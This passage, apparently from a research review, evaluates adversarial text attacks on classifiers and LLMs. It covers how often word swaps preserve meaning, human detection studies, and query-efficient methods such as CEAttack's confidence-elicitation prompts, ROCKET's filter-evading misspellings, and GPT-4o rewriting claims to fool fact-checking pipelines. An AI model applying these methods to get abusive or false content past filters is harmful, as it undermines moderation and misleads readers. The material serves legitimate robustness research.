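With q at 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of preserving the text's meaning. The chance falls to 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the attacks on AG News and Yelp, the estimate was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

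The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate generous, since readers are less likely to accept several changes together. It could also make the estimate too low, because good swaps may cluster in texts that have many words with close synonyms. In the extreme case, where 24% of attacks made only good swaps and the rest made only bad ones, 24% would be valid however many words they changed.

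The standard is also much stricter than keeping the correct label, because a swap can distort one phrase without changing the overall opinion. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, describe an IMDB review that calls a film one of the "dullest" its writer has seen. TextFooler changed the word to "neatest" and the classifier's prediction became positive. The swap reverses the meaning of the phrase, but readers of the whole review still gave it the most negative rating.

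Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues ran four attacks against a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews and had about three or four people rate the sentiment of each altered review. Among the texts that fooled the classifier, the average rating matched the original sentiment for 93% of TextFooler's, 86% of the genetic attack's, and 82% each of BAE's and particle swarm search's. These figures are somewhat inflated because the analysis leaves out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

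Attacks more often change the label people give when the text is short. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews of up to 50 words that nine attacks had altered to fool DistilBERT. People gave the original label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. The 28.1% disagreement on altered texts overstates the damage, because people also disagreed with the labels of 11.2% of the unaltered texts. The table gives the results for each attack, including how often people thought a computer had altered the text.

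| Attack | Original label kept | Meaning preserved, out of 4 | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov's greedy attack | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
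| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |

Text altered by the first four attacks kept its label almost as often as unaltered text did, even though people rated the attacks poorly for preserving meaning. This helps reconcile Morris and colleagues' low ratings for TextFooler with Jin and colleagues' finding that people gave 92% of MR sentences the same label before and after the attack. The altered sentences usually expressed the same opinion, but their meaning had changed somewhat.

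BAE and CLARE have the opposite fault. Their texts were among the least suspicious, but people gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks take their substitutes from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the sentence whether or not they mean the same as the originals. In an example from *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), BAE changed "resembles a bad high school production" to "resembles a great high school production", so the target's new, positive prediction is reasonable.

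### The claim that 90% of altered texts are invalid

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts, and state in *Adversarial GLUE* that around 90% of the texts that attacks produced either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes a benchmark for Tibetan, cites this widely repeated figure to argue that human checks are indispensable. The Tibetan benchmark includes a text only if every annotator scores it 4 or 5 for acceptability.

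The 90% figure reflects both automatic filters and human judgements. Before anyone read the texts, Wang and colleagues removed 60% to 80% of them, mainly because they did not fool every one of the three models used to build the benchmark or had more than 15% of their words changed. Failing to fool another model is not evidence that a text's meaning changed. Five people then labelled each remaining text, which passed if at least four chose the original label.

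The human check rejected about 50% to 70% of the remaining texts, around 30% to 40% because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. That is a serious loss, especially as earlier filtering had already removed the most heavily edited texts. After all the filtering, success rates were below 11% for every attack and task, but they also count only texts that fooled all three models.

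TextBugger, which misspells words, generally did best. On SST-2, its Fleiss' kappa before filtering was 0.50, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the attacks that swap words. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Readers can usually tell what a misspelt word should be, but they have to guess when a synonym is wrong.

### How easily readers notice the changes

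Morris and colleagues also asked people to tell original MR sentences from ones TextFooler had altered. Judges were right 69.2% of the time. They recognised 57.0% of the altered sentences and wrongly marked 18.6% of the originals as altered. With the stricter rules, accuracy fell to 58.8%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested more attacks and found similar rates. Their participants judged 60.3% of altered texts and 21.4% of originals to be computer-altered. Participants found 45.3% of the changed words in the altered texts they suspected, and 52.4% in a separate task when they were told how many words had changed.

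The survey probably overstates how noticeable a typical attack is. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across edit rates up to 40%, so their sample had a larger share of heavily edited texts than the attacks would normally produce, and people were more suspicious of texts with more changes. People also suspected 86.8% of the texts they found least clear, compared with 25.5% of those they found clearest.

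Two surprising results reported by Dyrmishi and colleagues may come from misreading a questionnaire answer. They report that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than of texts without them (73.0%), and that people saw fewer errors in more heavily edited texts, whereas LanguageTool found more. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that there were no errors. If the analysis took "yes" to mean that there were errors, correcting it would reverse both results, and neither would be surprising.

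An odd word affects a reader's impression of a long review much less than their impression of a single sentence. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had people rate naturalness from 1 to 5 and compared each altered review with its original. Among altered reviews that fooled the model and kept their sentiment, the average rating fell by 0.67 for TextFooler, 0.20 for BAE and 0.17 for particle swarm search, and rose by 0.16 for the genetic attack. These small drops are therefore consistent with the high detection rates on single sentences.

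### Whether attackers need to hide

Many researchers treat noticeable changes as a failure. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, says practical attacks need changes that readers can't perceive and that preserve grammar and meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also says attacks must be imperceptible.

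The requirement comes from research on images, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that it suits real attackers even there. They describe five levels of restriction:

- The attacker must make a change that nobody can distinguish from the original.
- The attacker may change a given input visibly but must preserve its content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers only want to see the fight.
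- The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine.
- The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain message or function. A spammer can write an advertisement from scratch.
- The attacker may submit anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would face the first restriction and found no compelling case. They accept that subtle changes can help delay detection, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can still make an obvious one.

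Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They rank preserving the message above the quality of the writing, because someone posting abuse wants to get past a filter and still be understood. To imitate real attackers, they built ROCKET, which needs only the target model's labels and uses simple tricks such as writing "foolish" as "foo lish" or adding unrelated words to the end of a message.

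The table shows part of their comparison, which gave every attack only the labels from the target, a BERT classifier. The success rates and query counts are for a set of offensive tweets. The human scores, out of 2, show how well toxic messages kept their meaning. DeepWordBug is an older attack that misspells words, shown at its stronger setting.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Meaning kept, out of 2 |
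|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| Particle swarm | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |

ROCKET's messages look tampered with, but nearly all of them kept their meaning. BERT-Attack's score suggests that most of its successful attacks would be useless to someone who wanted to send the original insult.

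Crude tricks also have limits. ROCKET succeeded on only 1.1% of texts in one set of spam emails and 6.5% in another. Dyrmishi and colleagues left misspelling attacks out of their survey because readers easily spot the misspellings and a spelling checker can often undo them.

Some attackers do need natural text. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news has to convince people after it gets past the filter, and a story about "Donald Hobo" won't do that. Chen and colleagues concede the same for fake news and spam. Whether clumsy wording matters therefore depends on the reader. The target of an insult will understand it despite a stray space, while a shopper may ignore a fake review that makes little sense. In both cases the attack fails if the changes destroy its message.

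### Language models as judges

Human studies are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to judge altered texts. The usual check is whether a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two judges as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Two judges who agree on 82% of texts when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.64.

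*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests attacks that reword a language model's input to make it produce false statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, judged whether each rewording had kept the meaning, and two people judged 150 of the same examples. Gemini agreed with each person (kappa 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63).

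By this measure, the model was as good as a second human judge. But the two human judges often disagreed about whether two texts meant the same thing, so neither human nor model judgments can establish a small difference between attacks. The two people agreed more closely (kappa 0.79) on whether the model's answer contained a false statement.

There is less evidence about judging naturalness. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) trains a model to imitate GPT-4's ratings of altered program code, compares the model's scores with those of six experienced programmers, and reports that the model can effectively stand in for human judges. However, the attacks it studies rename variables and functions, so the result may not hold for unnatural word choices in ordinary prose.

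### Attacks that stay faithful

Strict thresholds can also reject good rewordings. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some swaps with similarities well below Morris and colleagues' limits. A threshold set where the average rating reaches "agree" will exclude some good swaps and admit some bad ones. The success rates of 5.3% to 14.8% therefore measure what one attack can achieve under cautious automatic rules. The share of texts that have a faithful rewording BERT misclassifies could be higher.

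Some of the attacks that pass these rules are convincing. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive. Another successful attack made an equally mild change, from "clever bits" to "clever traits", but the classifier was originally only 61% confident.

AdvGLUE contains many texts that people have checked. DeBERTa, which played no part in selecting them, classified an average of 65.1% correctly across the five tasks when TextFooler had made the changes, compared with an average score of 92.7 on the ordinary versions. The texts were selected for having already fooled three other models, so this result doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, but it does show that faithful rewordings can expose weaknesses that several models share.

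An attacker who can choose the starting text has more options. Zhang and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers trained to withstand synonym swaps. For about 96% of the sentences in the SST-2 test set, they found a nearby sentence in which a single synonym swap changed the prediction. The nearby sentences differed from the test sentences by 1.3 words on average, and could differ in meaning too, since only the final swap had to preserve meaning.

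However, some of the swaps they counted change the meaning of the text. In one of their examples, the prediction changes when "bad" is replaced with "unhealthy" in a description of a high school production. The synonyms come from the same kind of embeddings that TextFooler uses, so the 96% figure probably includes some damaged text.

Rewriting longer passages may preserve naturalness better than swapping words. Human judges rated *Q-FAKER*'s altered texts slightly more natural than the originals, at 4.11 versus 3.93 out of 5 on one dataset and 3.87 versus 3.64 on another. But they gave lower ratings for meaning.

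### Can people do better?

If the damage came mainly from careless algorithms, people should be able to write better attacks. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this with 43 crowdworkers, who attacked the same 170 IMDB reviews as the four programs. The workers could replace individual words but not add or delete any. They saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt, and the screen highlighted the words that most affected its prediction.

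The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could change words freely, but on only 48.8% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Other readers judged that only 58% of the successes under those constraints kept their original sentiment. TextFooler had a 99.4% success rate, and 93% of its successes kept their sentiment.

The workers' successful attacks that kept the sentiment took 10.9 queries on average, compared with 293 for BAE, 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for particle swarm search. The workers' figure excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting, which would add roughly one per word.

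In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) studied how the workers chose their words, using only texts that had kept their sentiment. TextFooler's substitutes were typically about 12 times rarer than the words they replaced, while the workers' were only about 1.8 times rarer. The workers' substitutes were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program except the genetic attack.

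The workers' low success rate fits Morris and colleagues' view that faithful word swaps that fool a good classifier are hard to find. It can't show how rare such swaps are, because the workers made only a handful of attempts and a program can test thousands. The restriction to single words may also have made the task harder, since someone who wanted to disguise an opinion would normally rephrase the whole sentence.

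## What graded feedback adds when constraints and budgets are equal

Graded feedback is any response, such as the target's scores, that shows an attacker how close a failed attempt came to success. Published success rates are a poor guide to its value because attacks that use scores usually follow different rules from attacks that don't. Morris and colleagues compared attacks and showed that these rules can matter far more than the search method.

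A fair test would give two attackers the same candidate words, constraints and query budget, and show the target model's scores to only one. Several experiments come close, but each leaves something unequal.

### One attack, with and without scores

*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* introduced HydraText, an attack that can run with scores or with labels only. It starts from the original text and rates each altered version by how well it fools the target, how few words it changes and how similar it is to the original. When a version fails to fool the target, the score-based attack uses 1 minus the probability of the correct label as the first rating. The label-only attack instead uses the number of changed words, on the assumption that a more heavily edited text is closer to fooling the target.

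HydraText keeps at most one version for each number of changed words. In every round it picks a version at random and makes three variants: one with another word replaced, one with an original word restored, and one with one substitute swapped for another. It can use up to 6,000 queries per text.

In an invented example, two failed versions of a sentence each have two changed words. The first lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.55 and has a similarity of 0.90 to the original. The second lowers the probability only to 0.80 but has a similarity of 0.95. HydraText keeps the first version if it has the scores, because that version is nearer to success. Labels alone don't show which version is nearer, so HydraText would then keep the second, which is more similar to the original.

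The table shows results against BERT. Each cell gives the success rate, the edit rate and the average number of queries.

| Test set | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100.0%, 3.7%, 1,324 | 99.95%, 4.0%, 1,229 |
| MR | 86.1%, 10.8%, 272 | 93.9%, 9.1%, 955 |
| AG News | 75.0%, 11.7%, 1,357 | 96.3%, 8.7%, 3,804 |
| SNLI | 92.2%, 10.3%, 125 | 94.9%, 9.9%, 481 |

The label-only version of HydraText succeeded more often on three of the four test sets and changed fewer words on those three. The likely reason is that the two versions used different word lists. The version with scores took its substitutes from HowNet, while the label-only version used a list of synonyms. Lacking scores can't itself be an advantage, since an attacker who has them could ignore them. The word lists may also explain part of the difference in queries, because HydraText stops early once it has tried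 every one-word variation on its best text, and a longer list gives it more variations to try.

Attacks compared within each setting use the same word list. On MR, the score-based version succeeded slightly more often than particle swarm search (86.1% against 84.6%) with about half the queries. The label-only version succeeded more often than HLBB, the 2020 label-only genetic attack (93.9% against 89.1%), but needed 955 queries to HLBB's 544.

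In a human study, five film fans labelled altered MR sentences and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a person had written them. The majority gave the original label to 77.8% of HydraText's sentences, 66.7% of the swarm attack's and 63.0% of HLBB's. The average ratings, in the same order, were 3.59, 3.18 and 2.96. In one sentence, HydraText changed "a solid performance" to "a dependable performance", the swarm attack changed it to "a much performance" and HLBB changed it to "a sturdy discharging".

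The study is weak evidence about feedback because it doesn't report whether HydraText's sentences came from the score-based or the label-only version. The sample may also be small. The paper mentions 400 altered texts, but its percentages (77.78%, 66.67% and 62.96%) match 21, 18 and 17 sentences out of 27, or the same shares of a multiple of 27. If each attack had only 27 sentences, HydraText led the swarm attack by three.

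### How thoroughly an attack uses the scores

Yoo and colleagues kept the word lists and constraints fixed and changed only the search. All their attacks had access to scores, though one of the word rankings also used gradients. A word-ranking attack scores the candidates for one word at a time. Their greedy search scores every permitted replacement at every position before each change. Beam search does the same but keeps several promising versions of the text instead of one. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, later ran the same searches with only one constraint, a limit of 50 neighbours per word.

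The table gives success rates and average numbers of queries for attacks on BERT with MR sentences. The strict synonyms must have a word similarity of at least 0.9.

| Search | Strict synonyms | HowNet | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6%, 12 | 48.8%, 49 | 99.6%, 173 |
| Leave-one-out ranking | 17.0%, 29 | 53.6%, 59 | 99.8%, 148 |
| Greedy search | 20.6%, 35 | 78.6%, 214 | 100%, 1,112 |
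| Beam search, eight versions | 21.8%, 175 | 81.2%, 632 | 100%, 2,504 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8%, 2,413 | 82.4%, 2,039 | 100%, 4,010 |

With strict synonyms, every search method succeeds on about a fifth of the sentences, because there are few substitutes to try. Berger and colleagues found that words in the synonym embeddings have on average only 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.9, or 2.63 if words with no such neighbours are excluded. An attacker who picks one of two or three substitutes at random will often pick the best one.

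With HowNet, which offers more choice of substitutes, the thorough searches succeed far more often than the word-ranking attacks. Part of this gap may arise because, in Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode, a word-ranking attack stops as soon as it reaches a word with no permitted substitute. PWWS, which prioritises words with effective substitutes, would be less likely to stop early, and it succeeded on 73.6% of the sentences.

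Without constraints, nearly every attack succeeds, and a thorough search helps by changing fewer words. Greedy search changed 9.2% of the words, the leave-one-out attack 16.4% and the random-order attack 20.2%.

Berger and colleagues also tested an attack that uses far fewer queries. It goes through the words in random order, tries one random neighbour for each and keeps the swap if the score improves. With repeated passes over the sentence, it succeeded on 17.3% of MR sentences under the strict constraints, about the same as the leave-one-out attack, with half the queries. Without constraints, it succeeded on 98.7% with only 16 queries but changed 37.5% of the words.

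They conclude that the usual benchmarks are too easy and the constraints too strict for useful research on search methods, but the HowNet results suggest this doesn't hold for every word list. The random attack queries the target after every swap and uses the score to decide whether to keep the swap, although the abstract describes the simple attacks as working "without querying the target function". Its success shows that a few scores can be enough, but it isn't evidence about attackers who have no scores.

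Success depends on how far the replacement is from the original word. In another test, they took one neighbour for each word without comparing candidates. Without constraints, choosing the farthest of the 50 neighbours succeeded on 78.3% of MR sentences, while choosing the closest succeeded on 55.5%. The farthest neighbours are also the most likely to change the meaning.

Berger and colleagues designed their main attack, DiscreteZOO, to make fuller use of the scores. It tests several neighbours of a word, uses the changes in score to estimate which direction in the embedding space raises the loss, and moves to a word in that direction. A similar method works well on images. On MR without constraints, DiscreteZOO succeeded on 97.9% of sentences with 119 queries and changed 17.8% of the words. The leave-one-out attack needed 29 more queries but succeeded slightly more often and changed fewer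 words.

### What a tight budget favours

The best search depends on how many queries the attacker can make. When Yoo and colleagues varied the limit, the word-ranking attacks did best on Yelp and MR at small budgets, and greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. The genetic and swarm attacks did worse. At the smallest budgets, even a random order did better than leave-one-out ranking, because the attack could start replacing words immediately. On the short SNLI texts, ranking the words did not help enough to justify the queries it used.

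Thorough searches need many more queries as texts get longer. With HowNet substitutes on Yelp, the leave-one-out attack succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with 364 queries, while beam search with eight versions succeeded on 95.6% with 19,810. Few attackers would make that many extra queries for about four more successes per 100 reviews.

But the extra queries did reduce the damage to the texts. To compare the searches fairly, Yoo and colleagues measured quality only on texts that every search had altered successfully. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp with HowNet substitutes. Each query count is an average over all of that search's successes.

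| Search | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, eight versions | 2.4% | 0.947 | 21% | 19,810 |
| Greedy search | 2.5% | 0.945 | 23% | 3,668 |
| Leave-one-out ranking | 5.1% | 0.919 | 46% | 364 |
| Gradient ranking | 5.6% | 0.913 | 45% | 189 |
| Particle swarm | 6.1% | 0.913 | 62% | 62,346 |
| Words in random order | 7.5% | 0.898 | 75% | 279 |

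This is good evidence that graded feedback can help an attack succeed with fewer changes to the text. The fairest comparison is between the leave-one-out and random-order attacks, which had the same reviews and candidates and used similar numbers of queries. Ranking the words by score cut the number of changes by about a third. But more queries don't guarantee fewer changes. The swarm attack used by far the most queries and changed more words than the leave-one-out attack.

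### Why average edit rates mislead

Most papers average the edit rate over each attack's own successes, which penalises attacks that succeed on difficult texts. Suppose two attacks each try the same 50 texts. Attack A fools the target on 20 easy texts and changes 3% of the words in each. Attack B does exactly the same on those 20 and also succeeds on 20 harder texts, with 8% of the words changed. B's average edit rate is

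(20 × 3% + 20 × 8%) / 40 = 5.5%.

B looks clumsier than A, although it treats the shared texts identically and succeeds on twice as many.

The results for OASIS, the chain of label-only attacks that Chen, Xiao and Liang assembled, show the same pattern. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, OASIS succeeded on 56.5% of questions and changed 4.4% of the words on average. A chain of the three attacks that did best separately succeeded on 49.5% and changed 4.1%. If OASIS fooled the model on the same 49.5 questions in every 100 with the same edits, the other seven would have an average edit rate of

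(56.5 × 4.4% − 49.5 × 4.1%) / 7 = 6.5%.

That is well within the 10% limit, so OASIS's average could be higher even if it does no extra damage to the shared questions. Chen, Xiao and Liang give the same explanation, that the additional successes are harder cases. They also found that weakened versions of OASIS had lower edit rates on Yahoo, which they attribute to those versions succeeding only on easy texts.

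Comparing attacks on shared texts, as Yoo and colleagues did, removes the bias but leaves out the harder texts. It also leaves very few texts if one of the attacks is weak. A better solution is to plot the success rate against the edit rate allowed. For each limit ρ, the curve shows

S(ρ) = (texts fooled with an edit rate of at most ρ) / (texts attacked).

In the example, the two curves would pass through these points:

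| Allowed edit rate | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 40% | 40% |
| 8% | 40% | 80% |

B's curve is never below A's, so B is at least as good at every editing limit. If two curves cross, the better attack depends on how much editing the attacker can accept.

Chen, Xiao and Liang plotted such curves for limits from 3% to 12%, using DistilBERT and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 as targets. On Yahoo, OASIS had the highest success rate at almost every limit against both models, so its lead there doesn't come from heavier editing. On SST-2, the curves were closer together, with OASIS at or near the top.

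Curves based on percentages are less useful for short texts. With a limit of 3%, an attack can change a word only if the text has at least 34 words. Most SST-2 sentences have 20 or fewer, so every attack must fail on those sentences. A limit on the number of changed words would make more sense for short texts.

The same paper comes close to comparing a score-based attack with label-only ones under equal limits. One of its baselines runs an attack called GSWSE, then tries TextFooler on the texts where GSWSE failed. Against DistilBERT on AG News, this chain succeeded on 36.3% of items and changed 3.0% of the words, while the label-only HQA-Attack succeeded on 32.5% and changed 6.0%. But on Yelp, the chain succeeded on only 18.4% of reviews and HQA-Attack on 73.9%. Chen, Xiao and Liang list the chain among label-only attacks and don't say whether TextFooler received scores, so we can't tell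 from these results how much scores help.

### Asking the model how sure it is

When a language model returns only text, an attacker can ask it to state its confidence and use the answer as a score. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, built an attack called CEAttack on this idea. It sends two prompts for each version of the text:

1. The first prompt gives the text and the possible classes, and asks for a list of the model's best guesses. CEAttack asks for 20 guesses on SST-2 and AG News and six on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge.
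2. The second prompt repeats the text and the guesses, and asks how confident the model is in each. The permitted answers are "Highest", "High", "Medium", "Low" and "Lowest".

CEAttack converts these answers into probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Each guess gives its class one point, plus five points for "Highest" confidence, four for "High" and so on down to one for "Lowest". One further point belongs to none of the classes. If α_c is the total for class c, the average probability of that class is

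μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ.

In a shortened example, the model makes four guesses about a review. Three are "positive", with confidence "Highest", "High" and "Medium", and one is "negative", with confidence "Low". "Positive" gets 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 points and "negative" gets 3, so the probability of "positive" is 15/19, or 0.79. After a word swap, the model guesses "positive" twice ("High" and "Medium") and "negative" twice ("Medium" and "Low"), and the probability of "positive" falls to 9/17, or 0.53. The label is still "positive", but the attacker can see from the lower probability that the swap helped.

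CEAttack picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each from the embeddings that TextFooler uses. It keeps a swap if the probability of the current class falls, and stops when another class has the highest probability. The most probable class counts as the model's prediction, so the attack directly changes the probabilities used to measure its success. Even after a successful attack, a user who asked for a single label might still get the right one.

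Formento and colleagues compared CEAttack with two label-only attacks, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, both of which start by over-editing the text. They ran each attack on 500 texts and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. The table gives the success rates.

| Target and test set | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, SST-2 | 8.43% | 9.73% | 19.73% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, AG News | 19.41% | 26.71% | 30.74% |
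| LLaMA-3-8B, StrategyQA | 24.67% | 29.67% | 45.67% |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 16.08% | 14.08% | 17.94% |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 26.43% | 20.00% | 38.33% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 26.23% | 30.99% | 39.26% |

CEAttack did best every time, beating the better of the other two by 2 to 16 percentage points. On SST-2 with LLaMA-3-8B, it averaged 25.6 queries per success, and SSPAttack averaged 82.95. The query counts are harder to interpret because Formento and colleagues define queries as calls to the model but appear to count CEAttack's two prompts as one. With one synonym for each of five words, CEAttack can test at most six versions of a text, including the original, and they report an average of 5.71 queries on AG News. With five synonyms per word, the maximum is 26 versions, and the reported average is 23.85 queries.

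An attacker who needs only a label can get it with one prompt, so CEAttack could require twice as many calls as reported. On SST-2, that would be about 51 calls per success, still fewer than SSPAttack needs. On StrategyQA, it would be about 22, slightly more than SSPAttack's 20.

When failures are included, the order on SST-2 reverses, with SSPAttack averaging 11.11 queries and CEAttack 21.81. SSPAttack's few successes took about 83 queries each, so its failures must have averaged fewer than five, which means it stopped almost immediately on most sentences. It might have succeeded more often if it had tried more random starts. The counts may also be incomplete, because SSPAttack's run took 23 hours and CEAttack's took 17.5, although CEAttack recorded about twice as many queries. CEAttack's lead therefore can't be taken as the gain from feedback at equal budgets.

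### How good a substitute is stated confidence?

LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B have downloadable weights, so an attacker can read their true probabilities. Formento and colleagues didn't run the attack with those probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of using them an attacker can get from the models' stated confidence instead.

They did test simpler and more elaborate ways of using the model's stated confidence. When the model made a single guess and gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, success against LLaMA-3-8B fell from 19.7% to 16.7% on SST-2 and from 45.7% to 25.9% on StrategyQA. The StrategyQA result is below SSPAttack's 29.7%, so the repeated guesses matter. CEAttack can also rank words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how the stated confidence changes. This raised its success on SST-2 to 28.3%, with 36 queries per success, but made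 almost no difference on StrategyQA, where the questions are short.

Asking the same question 20 times and counting the answers gave probability estimates of similar quality. Formento and colleagues didn't use this method in an attack because it would take 20 calls for every version of the text.

The main tests used settings that kept the model's answers almost free of randomness. With more randomness (a temperature of 0.7), CEAttack's success rate against Mistral-7B on AG News doubled to 78.4%. Some of this increase is probably luck, since an attack that tests 40 versions gets 40 chances of a random wrong answer.

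The attack also worked on GPT-4o, though less often. On about 95 SST-2 sentences that the model had classified correctly, SSPAttack succeeded on 5.3% and CEAttack on 14.6%. CEAttack reached 28.4% with a word ranking, more synonyms and up to ten changed words. On AG News, this stronger version succeeded on 14.8% of items and needed 412 queries per success.

Chen, Tang and Chen (*Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*) found that a model's stated confidence varies considerably with the wording of the prompt, even when its prediction stays the same. A change in stated confidence is therefore informative only if the attacker keeps the prompt fixed. Their attack uses several prompt templates to find vulnerable words and then combines word substitutions. They report that it improves success rate and query efficiency on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

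### What the confidence attack does to the text

CEAttack's texts were about as good as those of TextHoaxer, the better of the two label-only attacks. On AG News with LLaMA-3-8B, the average perplexity after the attack was 98.9 for CEAttack, 99.02 for TextHoaxer and 193.16 for SSPAttack. Average similarity was 0.93, 0.94 and 0.88, respectively. TextHoaxer had no access to scores either, so the lack of scores can't explain SSPAttack's poor result.

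These averages cover different texts for each attack. The originals that CEAttack altered successfully had an average perplexity of 72.0, while TextHoaxer's had 78.6, so perplexity rose slightly more for CEAttack. But CEAttack succeeded on 50% more texts than TextHoaxer, and the additional ones may have needed more editing. A third label-only attack, which asks the model to replace words in its own input, seems to have improved the text, with perplexity falling from 354 to 320, but it succeeded on only one news item, a success rate of 0.33%.

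The similarity threshold let through edits that no careful reader would accept. CEAttack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" in a film review to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and the prediction went from positive to negative. In a football report, "Injured Heskey to miss England friendly" became "Wound Heskey to senorita England friendly", with a similarity of 0.87. The attack had replaced the verb "miss" with a synonym for the title "Miss".

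Small changes can also alter the question in the StrategyQA examples. CEAttack changed "related" to "connected" in a question about whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The model's answer went from true to false, and the similarity was 0.94. The original question is about descent, while "connected" could refer to other links, so the first answer is no longer clearly right. Formento and colleagues report no human ratings, so we don't know how many of CEAttack's additional successes kept the original meaning.

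## Whether rewriting whole sentences with language models removes the trade-off

Word swaps limit how natural a text can be, because each substitute has to fit a sentence written around a different word. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence, choosing the words and grammar together. Current models rarely write clumsy English, so the main doubt is whether the new sentence keeps the original meaning. The attacker also has to find rewrites that the target misclassifies, which may take a lot of feedback or very little.

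### Rewriting without a search

PromptAttack, introduced in *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023), uses the target model to write the altered texts. It gives the model a text and its correct label, and asks for a version with the same meaning that the model would misclassify. It uses nine prompts for different kinds of edit, three each for characters, words and whole sentences. PromptAttack tries all nine results and keeps the successful one with the highest BERTScore. An automatic filter rejects versions whose BERTScore is too low, and character and word edits may change at most 15% of the words.

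Against GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, PromptAttack succeeded on 56.0% of SST-2 sentences, or 75.2% when each prompt included five examples. Averaged over six test sets, the rates were 42.5% and 48.3%. Much of this success came from having nine attempts at each sentence. With the paraphrase prompt alone, the attack averaged 9.6% without examples and 15.0% with them. These rates were higher than the 3.2% and 6.8% for the synonym prompt, but the paraphrases could change any number of words.

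PromptAttack has done far worse against stronger models. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, using sets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts in any set, even with the filters turned off. The tasks also differ from the earlier ones, so the strength of the models may not be the only reason.

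### Rewriting with ten pass-or-fail answers

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, added a search that needs only the target's verdicts. Their targets are fact-checking pipelines, which take a claim, look for evidence and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The attack works as follows:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the claim, following a set of written instructions.
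2. Four automatic checks test whether the rewrite is coherent and keeps the meaning.
3. The pipeline labels the rewrite true or false.
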